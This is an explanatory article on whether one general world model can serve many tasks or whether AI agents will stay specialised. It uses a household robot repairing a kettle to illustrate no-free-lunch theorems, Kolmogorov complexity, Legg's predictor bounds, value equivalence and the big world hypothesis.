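# General world models and specialised agents: can one broad model of the world serve many tasks?

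## The question and the main answers to it

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal model that predicts how an environment will change, particularly in response to an agent's actions. In the 1940s, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry small-scale models of reality in their heads and use them to try out actions before they move. For decades, engineers have controlled aircraft and chemical plants using equations that predict how the machinery will respond. Each of the engineers' models covers only one system, such as a reactor. Several research groups now hope to use large amounts of text, video and robot data to train one model that covers kitchens, roads, laboratories and conversations.

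Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build a general world model, and about whether one would be worth having. Some expect capable systems to remain specialised agents, whose training, model or tools fit one task or a narrow family of tasks. Others expect broad systems to do better because skills learned in one area are useful in another. A middle position is to store broad knowledge and build a small model from it when a problem comes up. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount of it comes from the word "general", which people use in at least three senses.

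### A robot and a kettle

Suppose a family asks its household robot to make tea on Monday. On Tuesday the kettle no longer heats, so the family asks the robot to repair it.

The state is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next, including where the kettle is, how much water is in it, whether it is plugged in, and whether the fuse in its plug has blown. The robot's cameras and touch sensors supply observations, which don't reveal the whole state. For example, a plug with a blown fuse looks the same from the outside as a plug with a good one. An action is anything the robot can do at a given moment, such as pressing the switch or turning a screw.

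The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it, in slightly fuller notation, as

p(s′ | s, a, e)

where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state and e the environment, here this kitchen and not the neighbours'. If the kettle is sound and full, pressing the switch leads almost certainly to hot water a few minutes later. If the fuse has blown, the same action leads to cold water.

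A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action. It gives the probability π(a | h, g) of taking action a, given the goal g and the history h of past observations and actions.

A world model is the robot's estimate of the transition function or of something close to it. Because the robot cannot observe the full state, the model often estimates p(o′ | h, a), the probability of the next observation given the history and the action. The robot can use the model to plan. It generates candidate sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each with the model, and scores the outcomes against the goal. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and repeats the process. Engineers call this model predictive control.

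A robot can make tea without an explicit world model. Its makers can train its policy directly by having it copy thousands of human demonstrations. According to Zhu, such a policy contains no explicit forecast of how the kitchen will respond, so the robot cannot easily compare alternatives, and its small errors can carry it into situations the demonstrations never covered.

The goal, g, appears in the policy but not in the transition function. The physics of a kettle stays the same when the goal changes. This is the simplest reason to hope that one model can serve many tasks, since an agent could learn how a kitchen works once and use that model for new goals.

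No usable model contains the whole kitchen. As Zhu stresses, a model captures selected properties that matter for some purpose, and the test of a good selection is what he calls control sufficiency. A compressed representation of the history is control sufficient if an agent relying on it can do as well on the decision problem at hand as an agent with the full history. To make tea, the robot can treat the kettle as a box with a switch that turns cold water into hot. That model is useless for repairing the kettle, which requires knowing about the plug, the fuse, the thermostat and the heating element, and the order in which current runs through them. A representation is therefore sufficient only for some set of tasks, and the hard question is how large that set can become before the model is too big to learn or too slow to use.

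World models also differ in what they represent. A video model predicts the next frame, pixel by pixel. A conceptual model works with concepts and the relations between them, such as that there is no heat without current, that a kettle in pieces is still one kettle, and that a table sawn in half is not two tables. Other models fall between these two. They compress camera images into a list of numbers and predict how the list will change. Those numbers may correspond to facts like "the water is hot", or to nothing a person could name.

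### Three things people call general

A *general method* is a learning procedure that works in many domains. A *general model* is a single trained model that covers many domains. A *general agent* performs in a new domain without anyone first fitting it to that domain. Researchers in this field conflate the three fairly often.

A training method can be general without producing a general model or a general agent. Suppose a manufacturer's engineers run the same procedure on ten thousand sessions of tea-making to get a tea robot, then on ten thousand broken kettles to get a repair robot. Neither robot's network would be a general model, because the tea robot's would contain nothing about fuses and the repair robot's nothing about milk. Neither robot would be a general agent either, because it couldn't handle a washing machine until the engineers ran the procedure again. The same was true of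 AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind mastered chess, shogi and Go. It used one algorithm for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the network for Go could not play chess.

A general model can also fall short of a general agent. If the engineers train one network on tea, repairs and laundry together, it covers three domains but may still be unable to use a sewing machine. A general agent also does not need a single general model. It might consist of a hundred specialist models and a dispatcher, as long as together they can handle a job that none of the models was trained for.

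"Without fitting" is also a matter of degree. A robot might handle the sewing machine at once, after two examples, after an hour of practice, or after a month of new training on a large computer cluster. Most people would call the first robot general and the last one specialised, but would disagree about the two in between.

### The case for specialised systems

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent attack on generality as a goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is a co-author. They criticise the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that can do whatever people can do, and begin by denying that people are general. They argue that evolution tuned humans for survival in the physical world, and that humans cannot perceive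 the tasks at which they are hopeless. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history. They argue that he is good only by comparison with other people, since a program that beats him is not particularly difficult to write.

Goldfeder and colleagues then give four reasons why specialists should outperform generalists. First, as a system with finite energy spreads its learning over more tasks, the energy available for each approaches zero. Second, under the no free lunch theorems, no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. Third, training a network on one task can make it worse at another, an effect called negative transfer, because the tasks compete for capacity or pull its parameters in opposite directions. Fourth, they cite results on the complexity of planning. Even simple formal planning problems become intractable in the worst case, but an agent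 can avoid this by restricting the environments, goals and actions it considers and exploiting their structure. Their main empirical example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and they conclude that an AI built for that task should not also do unrelated ones such as household chores.

The budget argument is weaker than it first seems. It is sound for an infinite collection of unrelated tasks, but nobody is proposing to train on one. With a finite collection, the outcome depends on how much the tasks have in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Making tea and mending a kettle both involve the kettle, the plug and the robot's own hands, whereas folding proteins and folding laundry have little in common. Much of the argument's persuasiveness therefore depends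 on which tasks are chosen as examples.

They also say that a broad system might match the protein specialist if it specialises internally, for instance by routing different inputs to different subsets of its parameters. Many large networks already work this way. Such a network is still one trained model that covers many domains, so it is a general model in the sense given above. On this reading, their thesis is about how a system should divide its capacity, and it allows a single system to hold all of that capacity.

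A possible objection to specialised design is that it has fared poorly in the history of the field. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this the "bitter lesson", that methods that use growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the domain. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but deny that it undermines their position, since future designers may need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working on proteins alone.

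Eric Drexler had reached a related conclusion seven years earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by way of software engineering. He objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He expects a growing range of services, each of which performs a bounded task. One of these services is the development of new services, which makes the range comprehensive, so he calls the picture "comprehensive AI services".

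In the kettle example, the family's request goes to a system that interprets it and perhaps asks whether they would rather have a new kettle. The system looks for an existing repair service and finds none. Development services then design, build, test and release a repair system, and monitor how well it works in people's kitchens. This produces a competent kettle-repairer without the tea-making robot having to learn repair, so any general intelligence belongs to the whole arrangement.

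Drexler argues that a general agent would add little of value, because customers want tasks done and a set of services can do them. He also sees practical benefits in keeping development separate from use. A translation system does not need the machinery for building AI systems. Developers can use far more data and computing power for training than any single use would justify, and they can pool experience from many copies, as when every self-driving car in a fleet contributes to the training of the next version. A stable product with a known purpose is also easier to test before release. He cites human organisations as a precedent, since division of labour already gives them abilities beyond those of any individual.

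Drexler's idea of specialisation differs from that of Goldfeder and colleagues because he limits a system's task but not its knowledge. His favourite example is translation. A translator, human or machine, does better with a knowledge of history, chemistry, psychology and engineering, and Drexler would accept a translation service with superhuman knowledge of them all. Its task would still be only to translate a text and then stop, so it would be a specialised agent with a very broad model inside it.

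People who worried about the risks of advanced AI had mixed reactions to the proposal. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post that grew out of several conversations with Drexler, calls the ideas important and well worth engaging with but is sceptical about many of the conclusions. Since then, services have multiplied, much as Drexler expected, but the systems behind them have tended to merge. One language model now translates, summarises documents and writes code.

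### The case for generality

In December 2025 Yann LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, arguing that human intelligence is specialised and its generality an illusion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both positions.

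Universal intelligence, a technical notion from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that does well across all computable environments. Hassabis makes a weaker claim about brains. He says they are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He says the same of foundation models, the large networks that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. A system with that kind of architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

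Goldfeder and colleagues reply that this misses the point. They consider it far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing-complete, and argue that even if so, people have finite memory, time and attention and can therefore handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

Both sides seem to be right about different things. Hassabis's argument supports a general method, meaning an architecture that could learn any domain. It doesn't show whether one trained model can hold many domains at once, or whether an agent will manage a domain it has never encountered. A blank network with enough memory might in theory be able to learn kettle repair, but it would be no help with a broken kettle until it had been trained.

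Hassabis's second argument suits the purpose better. LeCun had said on the podcast that humans are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through the tree of possible moves. The Decoder reports that Hassabis is impressed that people invented chess in the first place, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence about general agents, because people learned aeronautics even though natural selection had not adapted them to it.

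It does not refute the point about Carlsen, because the two arguments measure different things. LeCun and his colleagues ask how well a system does a given task compared with the best available machine, whereas Hassabis asks how many unfamiliar tasks it can do respectably. Which measure matters depends on the customer. Most families would be happy with a robot that mends a kettle about as well as a handy neighbour. An airline would want a higher standard from a system that inspects turbine blades, and would not care whether it could do anything else.

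*AGI safety from first principles* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gives an earlier, fuller argument for generality. It contrasts two ways of building a system that does well at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise the system for each task separately. In the generalisation-based approach, the system uses what it learned elsewhere to pick up new tasks with little or no task-specific training. Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, a powerful and general technology for which someone still has to design each appliance.

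Ngo's examples of the other approach are language models and people. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was trained only to predict the next word of a text, yet it achieved the best results of its time on several language tasks without further training on them. Evolution and childhood equip people with language, motor control, social skills and a capacity for abstraction, which adults reuse in their jobs, though almost none of that learning took place on those jobs. Ngo expects task-based training to achieve a lot where data are plentiful. He doubts that it will be enough for work like a chief executive's, where the tasks are too long and too varied for anyone to collect thousands of practice runs, so he is sceptical of Drexler's expectation that task-by-task development will scale to everything important.

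I think the argument from data is that a new service needs examples, and some tasks do not supply them.

Drexler could answer that the development services may draw on broad knowledge and so need few examples. The two views would then be close, differing in whether the generalising happens in the development services or in the deployed agent.

Ngo's human example is also limited, because it shows only that broad early learning can help with later tasks in one species, after a very long evolutionary history. We need experiments to find out how much of this carries over to networks that learn from text and video.

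### Broad knowledge, small models

The middle position is that planning needs a small model, but nobody has to train it in advance. Zhu explains the broad half of this idea, saying that an agent should acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physical dynamics and the consequences of actions, and adapt it to each environment and task instead of learning a separate model for each.

His formula for predicting the next observation shows one way in which broad knowledge can narrow to a particular case. Written as a sum over the possible states s and s′ and environments e, it is

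p(o′ | h, a) = Σ p(o′ | s′, e) · p(s′ | s, a, e) · p(s, e | h, a)

The last factor is the robot's uncertainty about which situation it is in, given what has happened so far. Before the robot touches the kettle, it could be in many different kitchens, with many different faults. If it presses the switch and the indicator light comes on but the water stays cold, a blown fuse becomes very unlikely and a broken heating element becomes more likely. The middle factor, the knowledge of how each kind of kettle behaves, stays the same.

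A full sum over every possible kitchen is far too large to compute. The robot might instead use its broad knowledge to build a small model of this one kettle on demand, with four parts in a row and one of them broken, and plan the repair with that. The weakness of this approach is that the robot may select the wrong parts to model. If it leaves out the thermostat, it may replace the heating element again and again, and more careful planning within the model will not reveal the mistake.

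### How far the sides agree

The positions are closer than they appear in the public quarrel. According to The Decoder, Hassabis grants that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree around the range of problems it is learning. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems to acquire generic knowledge through self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data by predicting some parts from others. They also favour world models for planning and for transferring skills to new tasks without extra training. In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks beyond the human range. They measure it by how quickly it learns something new.

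LeCun's interest in world models is, if anything, stronger than his opponents'. At Davos in January 2026 he said that he could not imagine agents that lack the ability to predict the consequences of their actions, and that nobody yet has a domestic robot because of the neglect of the physical world. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports these remarks along with Hassabis's list of what current systems lack, which includes learning from a few examples and learning continuously. These abilities are close to what Goldfeder and colleagues mean by adaptation. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, also named learning from experience as a missing ability, according to The Decoder.

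The answers still differ in substance. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that any single system will adapt as people do, and expect a hierarchy of diverse models instead. They also think that breadth reduces peak performance, though neither they nor Hassabis say by how much. It is also unclear how much new experience a system needs in an unfamiliar domain. If the robot can work out how to repair a kettle in an hour from what it already knows about other appliances, Hassabis could call that generality and LeCun could call it adaptation, and they would disagree about little except the name. If it first needs experience with ten thousand broken kettles, Drexler's development services better describe how kettles will be repaired.

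## Mathematical limits on a model of everything

Goldfeder and colleagues give four reasons for preferring specialists. The no free lunch theorems sound the most final, because no better-trained network can overturn a theorem. How much the theorems prove depends on the condition "averaged over all possible problems", which people tend to omit when they cite them.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered algorithms that search a finite set of items for the best one. A problem is a function f that gives each item a cost, drawn from a finite set of possible costs. The algorithm tests one item at a time, learns its cost, and uses everything it has seen to choose the next item, never testing the same item twice. After t tests it has a list d of t costs. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and for every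 t and d,

Σ P(d | f, t, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, t, a₂)

where both sums run over all possible functions f and count each one equally. Any measure of success that depends only on the costs seen, such as the lowest cost so far, therefore has the same average for every algorithm.

Suppose a kettle has three settings, each of which makes either good tea or bad tea, so there are 2³ = 8 possible kettles. A robot that tries two settings will find a good one on six of the eight, whichever two it tries. If setting 1 turns out to be bad, four kettles remain possible, and settings 2 and 3 are each good on two of them, so the first result doesn't help the robot choose between them. For the same reason, an algorithm that moves towards better results does no better, on average over all possible problems, than one that moves towards worse results, and neither does better than random choice.

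An earlier theorem of Wolpert's covers learning from examples. If every way of labelling the cases "yes" or "no" is equally likely, every learner labels half of the unseen cases correctly on average.

The theorem does not favour specialists, because a specialised program also does no better than random guessing when averaged over all problems. It does impose a trade-off, since an algorithm that beats random search on one class of problems must do worse than random search, on average, over the rest. But that class can be wide enough to include everything that happens in kitchens, on roads and in laboratories. These problems make up a tiny share of all possible functions, and nearly all the others have no pattern, so a broad learner can do badly on the others without any practical disadvantage. The theorem is also about algorithms, so it applies to general methods and only indirectly to general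 models.

*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) states a sharper version of the theorem, in which all algorithms perform equally on average over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling which item has which value always gives another function in the set. Kettles with a temperature dial fail this condition, because turning the dial up makes the water hotter, and shuffling the temperatures would give a dial that no real kettle has. A robot that knows this can find the right one of a hundred settings in at most seven tests by trying the middle of the range and discarding half each time, whereas testing at random takes about fifty on average.

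Wolpert and Macready anticipated the objection that real problems have structure. They agreed that no practitioner faces a uniform spread of problems, but argued that structure justifies a choice of algorithm only if someone knows what the structure is and builds it in. They supported this by showing that algorithms also perform equally well when averaged over all the ways of making some problems more likely than others. In their geometric picture, an algorithm performs well when it is aligned with the probabilities of the problems it is used on. Years of work on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, produced algorithms aligned with the maps that interested researchers. The question for general models is whether problems in very different domains share a structure that one learner could be aligned with.

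### Simplicity as the shared structure

The usual candidate is simplicity, and its standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The first million binary digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because any program that outputs it must contain nearly the whole record. Switching to another language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. No algorithm can compute K for every string, but compressing a file gives an upper bound on its complexity.

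Almost all strings are like the coin tosses. At most one string in 512 has a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, build their reply on this fact. Anyone who draws problems uniformly from all possible problems will almost always draw incompressible ones, on which no learner can succeed. They prove a version of the theorem that makes the connection explicit. Suppose n examples have random labels from C classes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average error on those examples of at least

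ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

Here c is a constant, and the error is cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier assigns high probability to the correct labels. Pure guessing gives an error of ln C. The subtracted term shrinks as the dataset size n grows, so a classifier can beat guessing on a large random dataset only if its program is long enough to memorise a large share of the labels.

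Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels in real data can often be compressed, which is almost never possible with random labels. They trained networks on a range of data tables and two standard collections of labelled photographs, then compressed the networks and used them to encode the labels. For most of the tables and both photograph collections, the compressed network and the encoded labels together took up less space than a plain list of the labels.

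They then trained image networks on tables of records, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, by turning the records into pictures with one pixel for each column. Image networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which does not help with such data, but they still predicted new records well. A theoretical bound on their error, based on how far the trained networks could be compressed, was close to their actual error.

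Language models also favour simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned exponentially lower probability to a sequence as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 had a stronger preference for simple sequences. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters generated simple binary sequences far more often than chance would.

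This is a good answer to Wolpert and Macready. A preference for short explanations is a specific structure, and standard networks already have it. But the evidence mostly supports a general method, since the researchers trained a separate network on each table. It leaves open whether one set of parameters can hold several domains, and whether knowing one domain helps with another.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program, rather than a person, could choose the right learner for each problem. If it tested 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-out examples and kept the best, they calculate a probability above 99% that the gap between the winner's measured error and its error on new data would be under 3.4 percentage points. (Their formula gives about 2.4.) The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They admit that nobody would run this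 procedure, so they also tried a more modest one, combining a small image network with a large one and adding a penalty for relying on the large one. Each network alone did well on only one size of dataset, small or large, while the combination did well on both.

They also accept that the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, isn't universal. It does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it can't run many simple algorithms, and it fails on some easy problems with a recursive structure.

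### The sequence that always does the opposite

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows how general a predictor could be if it had to handle only simple infinite sequences of bits. A predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and always produces a guess at the next one. It can use unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if, after some finite number of bits, it never makes another mistake. The sequences are limited to those that some program can generate, and the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

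For any predictor p, we can build a sequence of bits that p gets wrong every time. We run p before it has seen any bits and make the first bit the opposite of its guess. We then give p that bit, run it again, make the second bit the opposite of its new guess, and continue in the same way. For example, if p guesses 0 at first and then always repeats the last bit it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A better predictor would learn that pattern, but the same method would produce another sequence that it always gets wrong.

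The defeating sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor p. A program can generate it using only a copy of p and a few instructions for running p and flipping its output. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most K(p) + c, where c is the same constant for every predictor.

Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It cannot learn the sequence built to defeat it, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. Since its complexity is also at most K(p) + c, it follows that

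K(p) > n − c

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. Randomness doesn't remove this limit. If the predictor gives probabilities, a sequence can be built in which each bit is the one given the lower probability, and on that sequence the predictor will do no better than a coin flip.

Legg also shows that a complexity of about n is enough. His predictor runs every program of length n or less in parallel and predicts with one whose output matches the bits so far. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general method can tell a stalled program from a slow one. The predictor therefore also stores h, the number of these programs that produce output for ever. At each step it waits until h programs have produced enough bits. Once the sequence is long enough, only the endless programs get that far. There are fewer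 than 2^(n+1) programs, so writing h down takes about n bits, plus about 2 log₂ n bits to mark where the number ends. The smallest predictor that learns all sequences up to complexity n therefore has a complexity between n and n + O(log n), give or take a constant.

These bounds apply to a predictor that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. A sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million, but a predictor that always outputs 0 makes no errors after the random part ends. Another simple predictor can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block, however long and random the block is, once the block starts to repeat. Similarly, the location of every cup and spoon in an unfamiliar kitchen is a lot of information, but a robot with a simple learning program can observe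 and remember it. Legg's theorem limits the program that the learner starts with, but still allows it to gain a great deal of knowledge by observation.

Legg's theorem would be discouraging if the world contained every sequence up to some high complexity. It matters less if the world's regularities are compact, and the basic equations of physics, which fit on a page, suggest that they are. Most of what a robot has to predict also does not react to its predictions. Water, for example, boils at the same temperature whatever the robot expects. Legg's construction is closer to real life in games and markets, where rivals do react.

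Another encouraging result in Legg's paper is that one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates reasonably fast, however complex the sequence is. Here, "reasonably fast" means that from some point on, the program takes fewer than 2^n steps to reach the nth bit. After n bits, the predictor runs all programs of length n or less for 2^(n+1) steps each, keeps those that reproduce the bits seen so far, and uses the first of them in a fixed order to predict the next bit. The sequences that require a complex predictor therefore take too long to compute in practice.

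Nobody could run this predictor either. After only 100 bits, it has to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, more than 10^60 steps in total. Legg also points out that his lower bound holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, because flipping a predicted bit takes almost no time. So for any predictor fast enough to be useful, there is a sequence that it fails to predict and that takes only slightly longer to generate than the predictor takes to run.

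Compact laws would therefore make a short general model possible, but not necessarily fast enough to use. Simulating a kettle atom by atom from the equations of physics would take far longer than boiling it. The equations also leave out particular facts, such as whether the fuse in the kettle's plug has blown.

Legg extends his results to agents that choose actions, since they have to predict rewards. He also proves that any given formal system has a complexity threshold. For any level of complexity above that threshold, some predictors learn all sequences up to that level, but mathematicians cannot use the system to prove that any particular predictor does. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits and concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

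### What a model can leave out

An agent can be wrong about many things and still achieve its goals. Zhu's notion of control sufficiency, from the discussion of the kettle, expresses this in general terms. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact version for agents that plan with value functions.

A value function v assigns each state a number, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. A planner improves these estimates by repeatedly applying the Bellman update. For a policy π, the update is

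T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here E denotes an average, A is the action that π selects in state s, r is the immediate reward, and S′ is the next state according to the model. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The new estimate for a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and value function in those sets. Suppose the robot's only task is to make tea. A blown fuse and a burnt-out heating element are then equally bad, so both states have the same value, and a model that confuses them gives the same updates as the true one. If the family then asks for a repair, the values differ because a fuse is cheaper and easier to replace than an element, so the model that confuses the two faults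 is no longer good enough.

Adding a policy or a value function to the sets can only rule models out. The true model always qualifies, and it is the only one left once the sets contain every policy and every value function.

Grimm and colleagues also bound how quickly this happens. Take a world with |S| states and |A| actions, and assume that the agent already knows the rewards. The number of quantities in the transition function that can still vary without affecting the updates is at most

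|S| (|S||A| − mk)

where m is the number of independent policies. "Independent" here means that no policy in the set is a blend of the others, even if the proportions of the blend may differ from state to state. The number k counts independent value functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. At most, m can equal the number of actions and k the number of states.

With ten states and two actions, the transition function is a table of 20 rows, one for each state-action pair, with ten probabilities in each row. Each row must add up to 1, so only nine of its entries are free, and the table starts with 180 free numbers. (For mk = 0 the formula gives 200, because it ignores this constraint.) With two policies and three value functions, at most 10 × (20 − 6) = 140 numbers remain free. With two policies and ten value functions, 10 × (20 − 20) = 0 remain, so only the true model fits.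 With one policy and ten value functions, up to 100 remain, since an agent that always takes the same action in a state can be wrong about the other action there.

In this exact sense, a model that must serve every purpose has to describe the world completely and correctly. Real agents serve far fewer purposes. In a world with a billion states, requiring a model to be right for a thousand independent value functions, even combined with every policy, removes only about a millionth of the freedom in choosing the model. A model could therefore be useful for a great many tasks and still leave out nearly everything. However, planning for a single goal involves a series of value functions, and the model has to be right for all of them, so a thousand value functions may cover far fewer than a thousand goals.

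They also show that a model that gives correct updates for some value functions gives correct updates for every weighted sum of them. If a new task involves only such sums, and the agent knows its rewards, the old model handles it without any change. This gives a precise sense in which tasks can have enough in common to share a model. The bound measures how many models qualify, but a large number of qualifying models does not guarantee that any of them is small or easy to learn.

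Allowing an agent's model to be wrong about some things helps most when the model is too limited to be right about everything. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, which could be pressing a red or a blue button. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it lands in state 1, and states 2 and 3 both lead straight back to state 1. From state 1, the outcomes are as follows.

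| | Stay in state 1 | Go to state 2 | Go to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red button, in reality | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Red button, maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Red button, value equivalence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue button, in reality and in both models | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The agent should press the red button, which is more likely to keep it in state 1. But its model can express only forecasts in which states 1 and 3 are equally likely, so it cannot describe the red button correctly. Models are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed transitions most probable. Here, that produces a model in which blue is the better button. Fitting the model for value equivalence describes where the red button leads less accurately, because it assigns a probability of one half to an outcome that never happens, but the agent presses red.

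The paper's experiments compare the two methods on larger problems. In Catch, which has 250 states, the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling ball. In Four Rooms, which has 68 states, it walks through a small building to a square with a reward. In cart-pole, where the models are neural networks, it pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. For each problem, the researchers collected data by acting at random, fitted a model, used it to construct a policy, and measured the policy's performance in the real environment, with 30 runs for each setting. They limited the models' capacity by forcing their predictions through a small number of intermediate categories or, in the neural networks, a similar bottleneck.

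In the main comparisons on Catch and Four Rooms, the value-equivalent models beat the maximum-likelihood models in every case, with the largest margins when model capacity was most limited. They also did much better on cart-pole. Grimm and colleagues see the same principle in MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. However, each of their test environments had only one reward scheme. The experiments therefore support fitting a small model to its purpose, but they do not measure how much worse such a model performs when the purpose changes.

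### A world bigger than the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue in their "big world hypothesis" (2024) that an agent is always far smaller than its world. It cannot store the true transition function or the best possible policy, so it has to approximate them and keep learning. A robot with room for only one detailed appliance model does best to model the kettle while repairing it, then replace that model with one of the washing machine when it starts on that repair. A fixed compromise between the two models would be worse for both jobs.

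The idea goes back to earlier work on the theory of AI safety. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts an agent that is larger than its environment with one that is part of it. The larger agent can hold an exact model of the environment, work out the consequences of every course of action, and keep in mind every way the environment might be. An agent inside its environment can't straightforwardly do any of this. A complete model of the environment would include a complete model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the agent.

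In standard Bayesian reasoning, an agent starts with a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with its observations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent smaller than its world cannot store even one fully accurate candidate, so it needs another way to reason. In the kettle example, the sum over every possible kitchen was too large to compute. This problem is more basic, because no entry in the sum would be a fully correct description of the kitchen.

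Leung's *Learning in a Small/Big World* models a related contrast mathematically for people with limited memory. A learning problem is a small world if the number of possible states is much smaller than the learner's memory, and a big world otherwise. The best way to learn is almost Bayesian in small worlds but differs significantly from Bayesian learning in big ones, where apparent errors can be optimal, including persistent overconfidence and a failure to notice that two pieces of evidence are correlated. A designer therefore cannot assume that a method that is ideal in a small test world, or a weaker form of it, will be ideal in a big one.

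These limits do not settle the choice between broad and narrow systems, because they apply to both. Even a robot that repairs only kettles cannot fully represent its world, since it cannot track every crack and grain of limescale. The hypothesis is the strongest objection to a model that its makers train once and then freeze, whether the model is general or specialised. It also does not establish how much accuracy an agent needs. A small model can support perfect decisions if its errors do not affect the relevant value functions.

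*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, a 2025 conference paper, accepts the hypothesis but criticises how it is often studied, which is by imposing an explicit limit on the agent, such as a cap on its capacity. Such limits can be arbitrary and may hide the benefits of making the agent larger. The paper instead places the agent inside the environment, so that the environment constrains it however large it grows, and measures how well it can keep adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. In an artificial test problem, standard deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep adapting. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, did better as their capacity grew. However, a linear network can represent only linear relationships, so it remains unclear whether a network capable of running a household robot could keep learning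 in the same way.

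## Proofs that versatile agents must model their environment

The limits on what a model can hold would matter much less if a capable agent could do without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it could in his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation", proposing that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps looking at a kettle has little use for an internal model of it, since the kettle itself is always up to date and correct in every detail. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes his position as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without explicit representations of the world.

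Engineers have good reason to hope that Brooks was right, because an accurate model of a real system is hard to learn and its errors limit any agent that plans with it. Model-free agents, which go straight from observations to actions, have also succeeded across a wide range of tasks and environments. Richens and colleagues accept that this success largely supports Brooks's view. But a model-free agent might still have learned a model that its developers never asked for and cannot see.

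### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that an agent needs a model predates Brooks's essay. It is a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room.

The theorem is weaker than the title suggests. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby show that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action (a deterministic policy). Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as a model of the environment.

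Such a policy can contain no information about how the environment works. If the robot's only task is to keep the kettle switched off, it can press "off" in every state. This policy is deterministic and so qualifies as a model, though it contains nothing about water, heat or fuses. The theorem is therefore compatible with Brooks's position.

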